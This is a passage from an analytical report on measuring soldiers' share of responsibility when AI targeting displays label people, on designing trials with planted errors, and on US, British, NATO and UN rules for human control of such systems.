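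In this model, the person has the same share of the decision whether the weapon waits for approval or fires unless stopped. Douer and Meyer take this as a sign that in-the-loop and on-the-loop control sometimes differ less than people think. But the model leaves out time and assumes that the person always decides before the weapon acts, so the result does not support making weapons fire by default.

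### Predicted, measured and felt shares

Real users are not ideal, so *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) compared the predictions with what people do. In a simulated quality-control job, 60 students saw each item as a rectangle and had to accept or reject it. Defective items, 40% of the total, were taller on average, but the heights overlapped. A red or green light showed how an automated system had classified the item. Students earned one point for a correct answer, lost one for rejecting a good item, and lost two for accepting a defective item.

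The experimenters varied how much the heights overlapped, which gave half of the students a d′ of 1 and the other half a d′ of 2.3. Every student worked with two systems. The weak one flagged 69% of defective items and 31% of good ones, while the accurate one flagged 87% and 13%. The students judged 100 items with each system, and the first 50 were practice.

| Students | System | Predicted share | Measured share |
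|---|---|---|---|
| Poor view (d′ = 1) | Weak | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Poor view (d′ = 1) | Accurate | 0.12 | 0.46 |
| Good view (d′ = 2.3) | Weak | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Good view (d′ = 2.3) | Accurate | 0.47 | 0.60 |

The largest gap is in the second row. Students with a poor view kept almost four times the share an ideal user would have, because they overrated their own judgement compared with the system's. They reached a d′ of 2.0 with the system, whereas the system alone reached 2.3, so they would have done better by copying the light. A rule that only required a larger human share would have rewarded the behaviour that made their results worse.

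A second experiment compared two accurate systems with different thresholds, using 30 other students who all had a poor view. One system's threshold was so low that it showed red for 80% of items. About half of its red lights were wrong, but 99% of its green lights were right. The model predicted that the students' share would be 0.73 with this system, and the measured share was 0.85. With the system whose threshold suited them, the predicted share was again 0.12 and the measured share was 0.43.

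With the low-threshold system, the students reached a d′ of only 1.0, no better than they did unaided, although an ideal user would have reached 1.4. They fell short mainly because they did not trust the green lights enough. A detector with a very low cut-off could affect soldiers similarly. They would make more of the decisions themselves but gain little from the software, even when the lack of an alert was good evidence that nothing was there.

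Douer and Meyer report a correlation of 0.98 between the predicted and measured shares across the six conditions. This is weaker support for the model than it seems, because a correlation shows only that two sets of numbers rise and fall together. In two conditions, the prediction was too low by more than 0.3. In both, a person worked with a much better machine, the situation that most concerns Douer and Meyer.

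The students also rated how much they had contributed, on a scale from 1 to 7. Those with a poor view gave themselves 4.3 with the weak system and 2.5 with the accurate one, and those with a good view gave themselves 4.9 and 3.9. These ratings followed the measured shares closely. However, the ratings depended more on the students' opinion of the system than on their actual share. If soldiers are similar, praise for a display could make them feel less responsible for a shooting, whether or not they had followed the display.

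The students had up to 30 seconds for each item and learned after every answer whether they were right. Soldiers often have less time and may never find out who they shot at, so they have fewer chances to learn how much to trust a label.

### Full blame for a share of zero

Other people may judge a decision more harshly than the person who made it. *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) examines a case from an Israeli dairy. When an alert reports that a milk tank is empty, the operator presses a button to flush it with detergent. About once a month, one of the 30 sensors fails and reports a full tank as empty. The alerts are right 99.975% of the time. The operators think they can tell from memory whether a tank is empty about 90% of the time.

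Flushing a full tank costs about 5,040 shekels. Climbing up to check a tank that turns out to be empty takes 15 minutes and costs about 750 shekels. If an operator gets an alert but believes the tank is full, the chance that it is full is still only about 0.2%, so the expected cost is about 11 shekels for flushing and almost 750 for checking. The ideal operator therefore always obeys the alert, and their share of the decision is 0.

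Five employees then judged an imaginary operator who had acted on a false alert and ruined about 2,000 litres of milk. The control-room operator among them assigned him little responsibility, but the other four, including the finance chief and shift supervisor, held him fully or almost fully responsible. Douer and colleagues call these answers anecdotal but see a risk that managers will blame people who were right to trust a machine. A soldier who follows an excellent display and kills a farmer could face the same blame.

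The shift supervisor reasonably argued that the operator could have called the shift manager, who in the story had filled that tank half an hour earlier. The calculation includes only two choices, flushing the tank or making the 15-minute check. For an operator who suspects that the tank is full, a call would be worthwhile if it cost less than about 11 shekels of working time. Soldiers may also have a quick check, such as radioing the neighbouring platoon.

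The result also depends on how much worse a mistake is than a needless check. On the dairy's figures, if flushing a full tank costs more than about 444 times as much as a needless check, an operator who suspects that the tank is full should check. Killing a civilian may well be more than 444 times as bad as waiting 20 seconds in cover. With an equally reliable alert, the soldier's best policy could therefore be to check whenever his own evidence disagrees with it, and his share of the decision would no longer be 0.

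### Judging one past decision

The share is an average over many decisions, so it is hard to apply in an inquiry into a single shooting. One label and one choice don't show how often the soldier would have decided otherwise. An older model by Chockler and Halpern deals with single events. It gives a person 1/(N + 1) of the responsibility, where N is the smallest number of other things that would have to change for that person's action to become decisive. If either of two officers can authorise an attack and both do, one officer's approval becomes decisive only if the other's is withdrawn, so each gets 1/2. Douer and Meyer object that this model is deterministic and can't account for uncertain evidence.

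In *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, Douer and Meyer (2023) propose two measures for a single event. The first concerns the information behind the decision. It compares the probabilities that an ideal user would calculate from the machine's output alone, from the person's own observation alone, and from both together:

information share = D(both, machine) / [D(both, machine) + D(both, own)].

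D is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 for two identical sets of probabilities and 1 for two that don't overlap. The information share is close to 0 if adding the person's own observation to the machine's output hardly changes the probabilities.

In their example, which translates easily to a checkpoint, 20% of figures are targets and the machine is somewhat more sensitive than the person. The machine labels a figure as a target, which by itself implies a 72% chance that it is one. The person's own observation by itself implies a 1% chance. Combining the two gives 8%. The distance from this combined result is 0.58 to the machine's and 0.16 to the person's, so the person supplied about 79% of the information despite being the weaker detector.

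The second measure is how reasonable the chosen action was, given what the person knew at the time. Each possible action has an expected value, calculated from the probabilities and the payoffs. The best action scores 1, and any other action scores

reasonableness = e^(value of the chosen action − value of the best action).

In the example, a correct decision earns 10 points, engaging a non-target loses 10 and missing a target loses 20. With an 8% chance of a target, engaging has an expected value of −8.4 and holding fire has one of 7.6. The person held fire, which scores 1 even though there turned out to be a target. An inquiry could use this score to distinguish a bad outcome from a bad decision.

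The score for any other action depends on an arbitrary choice of units. Engaging would have scored practically 0, because the two values are 16 points apart. If someone divided all the payoffs by 100, the difference would be 0.16 and engaging would score 0.85. The value of a civilian's life has no natural unit, so an inquiry could make the same shot look absurd or quite reasonable by choosing different units. It could still use the method to identify the best action, because that does not depend on the units.

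Investigators would also have to reconstruct what the soldier saw. A headset may have saved its own picture and label, but it has no record of what the soldier noticed by looking past the display or remembered from an hour earlier. If investigators leave out those observations and memories, the machine will seem to have supplied more of the information than it did.

### Why a coin toss scores 1

A deeper weakness of the average share appears when the soldier ignores the machine completely. Suppose 200 of 1,000 figures are targets, and the machine labels 90% of the targets and 5% of the others as targets. Three soldiers never look at the labels, and a fourth copies every one. The second soldier is exactly as accurate as the machine, but their errors are unrelated.

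| Soldier | Share | Correct decisions | Machine's errors repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tosses a coin | 1.00 | 50% | 50% |
| Ignores the labels, judges as well as the machine | 0.62 | 94% | 7% |
| Ignores the labels, never wrong | 0.39 | 100% | 0% |
| Copies every label | 0.00 | 94% | 100% |

The first three soldiers are equally independent of the machine, but those with better judgment score lower. A good soldier and a good machine often agree without influencing each other, because both are responding to whether the figure is a target. The coin gets the highest possible score because its result has no connection with whether the figure is a target.

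An expert who agrees with an almost perfect machine will therefore have a share near 0, even after examining every figure carefully. The expert might have made the same decisions with the display switched off. A soldier who did the opposite of every label would also score 0, since his choices could be predicted perfectly from the labels.

When the soldier makes the final decision, the share equals 1 minus Theil's uncertainty coefficient, a standard measure of how strongly two variables are associated, which alone can't show that one caused the other. Douer and Meyer state that the share approaches 1 as the person becomes far more sensitive than the machine. This is true if the machine is nearly useless, but a soldier who is never wrong, and so has unlimited sensitivity, has a share of only 0.39 when working with a good machine.

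Running the software with its labels hidden while the soldier decides, and then with them visible, can help to separate the labels' influence from simple agreement. If the soldier's share is 0.62 with the labels hidden and 0.20 with them visible, the labels have changed the decisions considerably. If it is 0.62 both times, they have probably changed little. *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) includes this kind of comparison in its definition of blame. It uses a causal model to compare two ways of making decisions, and discounts the blame according to how burdensome each would be.

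*Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025) points out that Douer and Meyer's model divides responsibility between only two parties, the human and the automation. The engineer who set the cut-off and the officer who chose the weights are counted as part of the automation, though they may have had more influence on the attack than the soldier.

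### Reading the share with other figures

Distinguishing a careful expert from someone who approves everything requires two more figures. The first is accuracy, with wrongful attacks counted separately from missed targets, because a total of 50% correct does not show that the coin-tosser engages about 400 people who are not targets. The second is how often the soldier agrees with the machine when it is wrong. In the table, the soldier who copies labels and the one who judges as well as the machine have the same accuracy, but the copier repeats all 60 of the machine's errors and the other soldier repeats only about 4.

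A low share of the decision for the soldier is no cause for concern if the soldier also rejects most of the machine's errors. How often the soldier accepts errors is hard to measure with a very accurate machine, because one that is wrong about 1 figure in 1,000 produces only about ten errors in 10,000 decisions. Testers would have to insert wrong labels on purpose.

The calculation also assumes stable conditions. Suppose a soldier behaves like the second soldier in the first table by day, with a share of 0.79, and like the first at night, with a share of 0.23. If an analyst combines equal numbers of decisions from both, the result is 0.57, which describes neither. Learning, fatigue and changes in how common targets are can distort the result in the same way. Douer and Meyer suggest repeating the calculation over time to see whether the result settles. An analyst can also calculate the share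 separately for day and night, or for quiet periods and firefights, if each group contains enough decisions.

The predictions for an ideal user also assume that the person and the machine rely on separate information, such as what a soldier sees and what a radio sensor picks up. A headset that uses the same night sensors for both the picture and the label breaks this assumption, and an ideal user who treated the label as independent evidence would become too confident. The formula can still calculate the soldier's share of the decision from his recorded choices, but the result does not show whether he agreed with the label because he trusted it or because the same poor sensor data led both him and the machine to the same mistake.

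## Testing a display before soldiers rely on it

A planned trial can distinguish mistakes soldiers make because they trust a label from mistakes that they and the machine both make because the picture is poor. The testers know who each figure is and control what the display shows. They could show some soldiers a thermal picture of a farmer at night with the label "enemy", and show others the same picture without a label. If 30% shoot in both groups, the poor picture explains the mistakes. If 10% shoot without the label and 30% shoot with it, the label has raised the share who shoot by 20 percentage points. This increase is erosion, meaning that the display has made soldiers worse at a judgement they could make better without it.

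### The same scenes at every level

In a full trial, each soldier would use seven setups: the unit's current equipment and one for each of the six display levels. If each level adds one function to the level below it, a change in results between neighbouring levels is probably due to the added function. A product with fewer functions needs fewer setups.

Soldiers who judged the same farmer seven times would remember him, so the testers build seven versions of each scene, with the same distance, light and object but a different person and street. They rotate the versions among the setups, and they also rotate the order of the setups to cancel out the effect of practice. Besides shooting or letting the figure pass, soldiers need to be able to wait, call a teammate or clear the graphics. The trial can then show whether a recommendation to shoot makes them use those three options less often.

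In most scenes the display is right. In the rest, the testers plant errors or add pressure:

| What the testers do | What it detects | What counts as erosion |
|---|---|---|
| Hide a telling detail, such as the shepherd's goats | Whether soldiers recover what a filter removes | They shoot the shepherd more often than with the full view |
| Mark a farmer | Whether they dismiss false marks | They shoot more farmers, or miss more gunmen, than without marks |
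| Leave one gunman unmarked beside a marked one | Whether they keep searching | They find him less often than without marks |
| Label a civilian "enemy" or an enemy "friend" | Whether they check labels | They make that mistake more often than with a mark alone |
| Rank a doubtful target first | Whether they consider waiting | They wait or check less often than with a label alone |
| Have the target surrender after the handover | Whether they can still stop the shot | They stop fewer shots in time than with an ordinary rifle |
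| Add radio messages to answer | How much attention they have left | They follow more wrong labels, or answer worse, as the level rises |
| Track their eyes | Whether they inspect the person | They shoot more often without looking at the hands, and make more mistakes |
| Allow 3 seconds instead of 20 | Whether checking depends on spare time | The harm done by wrong labels grows |
| Cut the network | Whether they depend on shared data | They act on frozen symbols, or do worse than with ordinary equipment |
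| Repeat the trial after six weeks of use | Whether trust grows or skill fades | They follow more wrong labels, or do worse unaided than before |

Soldiers make more mistakes under time pressure with any equipment, so testers have to measure how much more a wrong label raises the error rate when time is short. Suppose that soldiers with 20 seconds to decide mistake 10% of unlabelled farmers and 15% of wrongly labelled ones for fighters, and that with 3 seconds the figures are 20% and 40%. Haste alone raises the error rate by 10 points. The wrong label adds 5 points when soldiers have 20 seconds and 20 points when they have 3, and only that 15-point increase counts against the display.

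Eye-tracking needs similar care. It records where the eyes point, but soldiers in the 2022 checkpoint experiment often noticed people they never looked at directly. A soldier who looks less but makes no more mistakes may have become quicker. Testers can also pause a scene, blank the display and ask where everybody is, which measures what the soldier has taken in. *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing* (2023) links this knowledge, usually called *situation awareness*, to better performance and fewer errors. But a soldier may know where a man is standing and still accept a wrong label on him, so these questions can't replace the planted errors.

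In the network test, testers should announce some failures to see how well soldiers manage without shared data, and leave others unannounced to see whether the display makes it clear that its symbols are out of date.

A second unit should also take the first test and the repeat six weeks later, wearing the display only on those two days. Both units then get the same practice at the test, so if the first unit's errors rise more than the second's, the cause is probably its use of the display between tests.

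### How many wrong labels a trial needs

Suppose that soldiers follow 10% of wrong labels when the display only labels people. The testers want to notice if a display that also recommends shots raises this to 20%. The number of wrong labels they need at each level is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. The 1.96 limits the risk of reporting a difference that doesn't exist to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real one. The result is 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.16) / 0.01, or 196 wrong labels at each level. Twenty soldiers who each meet 10 of them would supply enough.

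A smaller trial, with 50 wrong labels at each level, would detect the doubling only about three times in ten, so a finding of "no significant difference" would be weak evidence against a doubling.

The formula applies to independent decisions, but decisions by the same soldier tend to resemble each other. If the correlation between them is 0.1, ten decisions by one soldier carry about as much information as five by five different soldiers. A trial that gave each display to a different group would need about 38 soldiers in each group. If the same soldiers use both displays, 20 to 40 in total should be enough, because a soldier's general habit of following labels affects both results and largely cancels out. The exact number depends on how stable such habits are.

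The rarer the software's errors, the longer the trial takes. If one label in 10 is wrong, a soldier has to judge 100 figures with each setup to see about 10 wrong labels. At 20 seconds per figure, testing all seven setups takes almost four hours. If one label in 100 is wrong, the same trial takes about 39 hours.

Testers can save time by planting more errors, but soldiers may then stop relying on the display, as they may have done in the 2022 checkpoint experiment. It is better to use more soldiers and show each of them fewer errors. If 98 soldiers each judge 200 figures at each level, and only 2 of the labels each soldier sees are wrong, the trial still includes 196 wrong labels per level. Each soldier would spend a little over an hour on each level.

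Increases in rare mistakes are even harder to detect. By the same formula, a test needs about 23,500 wrong labels at each level to detect a rise from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000. Even after n decisions without a mistake, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, so 300 such decisions do not rule out a rate of 1 in 100. No affordable trial can show directly that a display almost never leads to a wrongful killing. Testers can only measure more frequent errors, such as following a wrong label in a difficult scene, and use them to estimate how often wrongful killings would occur.

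Showing that a display does little harm also takes more data than detecting a large harm. Suppose an army will accept an increase of at most 5 percentage points in the share of wrong labels that soldiers follow, and the true share is 10% at both levels. The trial then needs about 445 wrong labels at each level for an 80% chance of ruling out a larger increase. The army should set the 5-point limit before the trial, because afterwards it would be easy to choose a limit that the display already meets.

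### What the Pentagon's tests recorded

The Army tested its first headset, IVAS, in much simpler ways. At the first trial with soldiers and marines, in March 2019, testers used focus groups, surveys and records of whether participants completed set tasks, according to DOT&E, the Pentagon's test office. The participants navigated with maps in the headset, looked for hidden people in poor light, and cleared six rooms of virtual enemies. Most of their answers were favourable. Army Times' *A mixed reality goggle with target ID tracking and weapon link* (2019) described a planned target-recognition feature for identifying "anything or anyone" in view.

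DOT&E recommended a harder test, in which platoons with the headset and a platoon without it would face a robust opposing force. It also recommended testing with open, contested and jammed communications. It suggested using the headset's recording tools, which could already log a soldier's shots and hits and replay the action. A log that also included every mark and label on the display would help reveal erosion.

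The 2021 report came closest to testing soldiers' judgement, because it assessed how well units with an early version could tell enemy from friendly forces, but DOT&E put the details in a restricted edition. The DoD Inspector General's *Audit of the Army's Integrated Visual Augmentation System* (2022) recommended that the Army define clear measures of user acceptance before the next soldier trial. Unless a programme sets the required level of acceptance in advance, it can count almost any survey result as a success.

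The main comparison took place at Fort Bragg in May and June 2022. An infantry company carried out two 72-hour missions with IVAS 1.0 and one with its current equipment. Soldiers also fired live ammunition on three ranges, by day and by night, with both sets of equipment. The company was more successful in its missions with the current equipment. DOT&E reported that soldiers hit fewer targets and engaged them more slowly with IVAS on the range where they moved and fired in pairs. Soldiers also complained that IVAS gave a poor picture in low light and that they could not tell friend from foe.

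This comparison lasted several days and exposed problems that a short demonstration might have missed. But soldiers used the old equipment for only one mission, so differences in terrain, weather or the opposing force could have affected the result. They may have shot more slowly with the new display because they were checking their targets more carefully, although the complaints about the picture make it more likely that they could not see well.

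The published results do not include how many friendly troops or civilians soldiers shot by mistake, or how often soldiers accepted or rejected a mark. DOT&E put its findings on jamming and hacking in a classified annex. In 2022 it called the demonstration adequate for assessing the headset's performance, but in its next annual report it wrote that it could not determine whether IVAS 1.0 was effective, because that version did not represent the one the Army would produce. The company's experience is still good evidence about the headset its soldiers wore.

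The last version, IVAS 1.2, got less testing. In August 2024, two infantry squads tested whether it fitted their weapons, whether its sensors met the requirements, and whether its network could support robots. According to DOT&E, the programme office did not intend its trials that year to take place in realistic combat conditions. The Army then cancelled the realistic assessment planned for 2025, and DOT&E will report on the successor, SBMC, instead.

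Operational units took part in trials in 2026, but neither the published account of the Rangers' trial of Anduril's headset nor the Army's report on Project Talon shows how often soldiers noticed that the software was wrong.

### NATO's methods and the blank thresholds

A NATO research group called HFM-330 took a broader approach, studying from about 2020 how people can keep control of military AI. Its final report, *Human Systems Integration for Meaningful Human Control Over AI-Based Systems* (NATO STO, December 2025), classifies control by when people exercise it (in real time or beforehand), who exercises it (one person or several) and whether it is direct or indirect. With a headset, the soldier who pulls the trigger has direct control in real time, while the engineer who set the cut-off months earlier has indirect control. A trial that varies only the soldier's situation therefore tests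 only part of people's control over the shot.

According to Nordic Defence Sector's *NATO report on human control in military AI*, the group proposes 17 methods, ranging from design guidelines to measures of situation awareness and training for organisations, but sees no universal solution. The group uses a "bow-tie" model to show how the methods fit together. Flemisch, Baltzer and colleagues, several of whom belonged to the group, had presented this model earlier in *Holistic bow-tie model of meaningful human control over effective systems* (2024). The model connects people and their machines with organisations, societies, the Earth and space, according to GovConExec's *NATO Report Examines Meaningful Human Control in Military AI Systems*. It can help a ministry decide where to intervene, but a test officer also needs a minimum score that a display must reach.

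Boardman and McNeish, two researchers at Britain's defence laboratory, get closer to one in *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*. Drawing on the group's work, they describe human control in six parts. The person needs freedom of choice, the ability to influence the system, time, an understanding of the situation, an understanding of the system, and the ability to predict what it will do. For each part, the group drafted example requirements that a buyer could write into a contract. One requires the system to provide "[sufficient time]" for a trained person to understand the situation, decide and act.

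Each project fills in the square brackets with a measurable value and a matching test. For the figure behind the wall, "sufficient time" could mean at least 25 seconds between the first mark and any prompt to shoot, which leaves time for a 20-second radio call. "Sufficiently accurate" understanding could mean that soldiers correctly state the source and age of a label in 95% of cases.

Leaving the values blank is reasonable because a rifleman and the crew of a rocket-defence system need very different amounts of time, but it also lets a buyer choose a value so low that any product will pass. Most of the requirements also concern what the system provides, not what people do with it. A headset could give every soldier 25 seconds and a clear account of the label's source, and soldiers might still follow most wrong labels. Boardman and McNeish expect many of the acceptance tests to involve users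 in live or simulated conditions, and those tests should include planted errors. NATO STO also acknowledged the gap in its summary of a symposium on human control in information warfare, which called for robust ways to evaluate such control.

The group's model of a system's life extends control beyond these tests to design, training, mission planning, the mission itself and a debriefing afterwards. Law, policy and military culture influence all of these stages, and the stages feed back into one another. If a squad reports a run of wrong labels after a patrol, engineers can change the design in response. Boardman and McNeish also want systems reassessed when they are joined in a network, because people may control each system well and still lose control of the whole. For example, a headset that passes on its own could fail once it shows labels from somebody else's drone.

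### How far a simulator predicts combat

A trial with hundreds of planted errors is practical only in a simulator, where testers can repeat a scene exactly and nobody gets hurt. But even small changes to a simulator can change behaviour a lot. Soldiers at the Army's virtual checkpoint, for example, answered much faster in the version with points, a threat score and a slight risk of being shot. If soldiers follow 20% of wrong labels in a simulator, the rate in combat could be much higher or lower.

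Comparisons between displays should carry over from the simulator to combat better than the rates themselves, because fear and tiredness affect soldiers whichever display they are wearing, though perhaps not equally at every level. A frightened soldier might skip the check that would have exposed a wrong label, which would make labels more dangerous than they seemed in the simulator, or might ignore the graphics altogether, which would make them less dangerous. No published study appears to compare how soldiers treat target labels in a simulator and in combat.

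Participants liked the IVAS headset in 2019 after short tasks, several of them with virtual targets, but soldiers who spent days in the field with it in 2022 preferred their old equipment. The hardware had changed in the meantime, so this comparison is not a direct test of the simulation. It does suggest that approval after a short session is a poor guide to how a display will perform several days into an operation.

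A field exercise can bring a test closer to combat conditions. Role-players can carry hoes or dummy rifles, laser transmitters can replace bullets, and testers can make the software show a wrong label at a chosen moment. The soldiers are tired, cold and carrying full packs, and they do not know which scenes the testers are evaluating.

Such exercises are too small to replace the simulator. If soldiers follow 6 of 30 wrong labels in the field, the observed rate is 20%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 39%. The exercises are more useful for checking whether the displays rank in the same order as in the simulator. If soldiers handled labels better than recommendations in the simulator but worse in the field, the army should trust neither result until it knows why the results differ.

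Records from combat could help later, since a headset can log what it showed and when the soldier fired. But a unit often can't find out who the soldier fired at, and investigated cases are unlikely to be typical. When a soldier held fire, there may be no record of whether that was the right decision.

### Retesting after an update

The software that soldiers carry into combat may differ from the version they tested. Microsoft changed the software of IVAS 1.0 and 1.1 after the 2022 demonstration to make the headsets more reliable. According to DOT&E, Microsoft tested the technical changes itself, and DOT&E staff observed part of the work. That level of testing may be enough for a fix that stops crashes, but a change to a detector is different because it affects which people the display marks.

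An update can make the detector more accurate and still lead soldiers to accept more wrong labels. Suppose the old version mislabels 50 people in 1,000, mostly shepherds at dusk. Soldiers have learned to double-check shepherds and catch 80% of the errors, so they accept 10. The new version mislabels 30 people in 1,000, but most of them are walking with crutches. Soldiers have not seen that error before and catch only half, so they accept 15. Testing the software alone would show 40% fewer errors, but testing it with soldiers would show them accepting 50% more wrong labels.

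Boardman and McNeish consider continued feedback especially important after engineers retrain a model or an army takes the system into a new environment. Moving a headset from a desert to a city can be as large a change as installing a new software version. They also expect it to be difficult to reassess human control quickly during an operation.

A full trial after every update would take too long if updates arrive every few weeks. Engineers could instead keep a library of recorded scenes and run the old and new versions on it. If the versions differ on 300 scenes out of 10,000, soldiers need to judge only those 300, plus some scenes with planted errors. The engineers who train the detector should not have access to the library, or they may tune the new version to do well on it. The library also needs scenes from recent patrols, because old recordings won't contain the enemy's latest vehicles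 or a new kind of friendly uniform.

A unit can usually keep the old version, whose errors it knows, until soldiers have taken this shorter test. An update that closes a security hole may be too urgent to wait, in which case the unit could install it at once and leave the labels switched off until the test is done.

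## Existing rules and proposals for limits

No treaty requires an army to find out how often its soldiers follow a headset's wrong labels. The closest requirement is in Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions. A state that develops, buys or adopts a new weapon, or a new means or method of warfare, must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States is not a party to the Protocol, but Pentagon policy has required legal reviews of weapons since 1974.

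The Protocol does not define "means of warfare", so it is unclear how far beyond the weapon a review should go. Smart Shooter's sight clearly needs a review, because it controls when a rifle fires. Goggles that show a map probably don't, and goggles that label people are a less clear case. The legal scholar Klaudia Klonowska has argued that states should also review decision-support software if it shapes decisions to attack.

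Even a review that includes the goggles may not reveal much about them. The lawyers look for uses that the law forbids, and a labelling display has many lawful uses, so it would normally pass. They could ask how often soldiers accept its errors, but the article does not require this. The Red Cross's 2006 guide to these reviews covers weapons that a state modifies after they have passed. On that reading, the lawyers should review a rifle sight again after its detector is retrained, but they might never review the same detector in goggles.

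### What American policy covers

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, last revised in January 2023, requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons allow people to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator, even if the operator can override it. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. The semi-autonomous category still allows many kinds of software, including programs that identify possible targets, point them out to the operator and time the shot.

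The directive does not apply to systems that are not weapons, which affects displays in an odd way:

| Product | Who selects the target | Likely status under the directive |
|---|---|---|
| Glasses that label people, worn with an ordinary rifle | Soldier | Outside it, because the glasses are not a weapon |
| Sight that marks targets and times the shot | Soldier | Semi-autonomous weapon |
| Display that sends the soldier's chosen target to an armed drone | Soldier | Part of a semi-autonomous weapon |
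| Display that starts a countdown on a target the software chose | Software | Part of an autonomous weapon |

The glasses in the first row may have more influence than the sight on whom the soldier shoots, but only the sight has to meet the directive's rules on interfaces. Those rules require that trained operators can readily understand the controls, see the system's status and switch functions on and off. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before use, but semi-autonomous weapons generally don't need this approval.

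According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the phrase about human judgment has lacked a clear definition. American diplomats have defended the vagueness by arguing that the right level differs between weapons and situations. That is true, but the vagueness also lets a programme manager call almost any level appropriate.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and requires a review every year. The update was due by 3 September, but public reports do not make clear whether the Pentagon issued it. The published part of the memorandum calls for AI that is reliable and controllable and that respects the chain of command, but it does not mention human judgment over the use of force. It defines controllability as the ability to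 monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action. A soldier can do this when a display marks a person, by looking at that person, but not when a filter hides things without notice.

The memorandum also directs agencies to ensure that no company can materially modify an AI system the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval. A supplier would then need approval to lower a headset's cut-off in a software update. Approval would not necessarily involve a new trial with soldiers, but the government could demand one first.

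NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes a revision of American targeting doctrine that the military approved in April 2026 but did not publish. The revised doctrine contrasts current practice, in which a human initiates actions, with future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The directive would class such a system as an autonomous weapon if the action were an attack. The doctrine also warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but doesn't supply them.

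A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. The official's statement does not contradict the doctrine, which concerns the future. Neither specifies what a person must know before approving a target the software has found.

### British and NATO policy

Britain's 2022 policy on military AI, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, covers software in general, so it applies to a labelling headset even though the headset is not a weapon. For weapons that identify, select and attack targets, it requires "context-appropriate human involvement", a phrase that Boardman and McNeish later tried to turn into contract requirements. A 2024 defence ministry directive requires project teams to assess and manage ethical risks throughout an AI system's life. A British display therefore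 falls under rules at every level from enhance to hand over, but none sets a maximum error rate or a minimum time to look.

In 2021, NATO's members agreed on six principles for military AI. One is governability, which includes being able to detect unintended consequences and switch a system off. In the case of the clinic that vanished from the patrol's display, an off switch would help only if somebody suspected that something was missing. The principles also call for traceability, and a network that passes on the word "hostile" without its source would fit poorly with that requirement.

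In 2023 the United States launched a political declaration, which more than 50 states have endorsed. It expressly covers decision-support systems and calls for training that reduces the risk of automation bias. Of these texts, it comes closest to addressing the problem of the headset, but it is not legally binding.

### The talks in Geneva

Diplomats have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. On 4 September 2026 a group of government experts adopted its final report by consensus. According to Prompt Media's *ONU discută reglementarea armelor autonome bazate pe inteligență artificială* (2026), the report contains elements for a possible agreement but leaves its legal form undecided. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous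 Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint appeal with Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots, urged states to spend one year turning those elements into a binding protocol.

The treaty's Review Conference, which met from 16 November, ended early on Saturday 21 November with a two-year mandate for the experts to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026) reports that about 100 countries had wanted binding rules soon, and that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The convention works by consensus among its 128 parties, so a small minority can block a treaty. Some observers and former military officials want states to prepare for talks outside the convention, where willing countries could proceed alone, though the states that make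 most of the weapons might stay away.

Even a binding protocol would probably not cover most targeting displays. The experts' working text in 2025 described a weapon that can identify or select a target, and engage it, without human intervention in those tasks. News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026), published after the conference, gives much the same definition, and the reports on the September text do not suggest that the experts extended it to decision support. Prompt Media cites the Israeli systems Lavender and the Gospel as examples of target-identification support, which it says should not automatically be confused with autonomous weapons.

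Under this definition, the talks do not cover displays that enhance, filter, mark, label or recommend, because a person still engages the target. They cover a display that hands over control only if the weapon then proceeds without a person choosing the target. A strict ban could even increase demand for advisory displays, because a manufacturer whose drone picks its own targets could take it outside the definition by adding a screen and an approval button, however little the person pressing the button knew. If the new instrument requires human control, the experts could close this gap by specifying what the person must be able to see and how long they must have to decide.

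### If-then rules

Amoroso and Tamburrini propose writing such requirements as if-then rules. The "if" part describes what a weapon attacks and where and how it operates, and the "then" part sets the least human control allowed, on their version of Sharkey's scale. By default, a human must select the target, either unaided (L1) or from a list (L2). States could agree on exceptions, such as supervised automatic fire against incoming rockets, but anyone who wants less human control has to argue for it.

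For displays, the rules affect only the last two levels. Enhancing, filtering, marking and labelling all count as L1 if the soldier picks a person and fires. A ranked list is L2, but a single proposed target that the soldier only approves is L3 and needs an exception. The rules allow a sight to time the shot at a person the soldier has chosen, but not a countdown on a person the software has chosen.

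The if-then form can do more than this if the "then" part also sets a display level. For example, a rule might allow the display to mark a target but not label it if the target is a person, civilians live in the area, and the picture and the label come from the same sensor. The condition about the area is useful because an "enemy" label is much less reliable where few people are hostile. The same headset could reasonably label figures in an evacuated trench line and stop at the edge of a village.

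Somebody would have to map that boundary and update it as families flee villages and return to them. The soldier must also notice when the display changes level. Otherwise, a soldier who has relied on labels all morning may assume the software has cleared an unlabelled man in the village.

### DiNapoli's case against the loop

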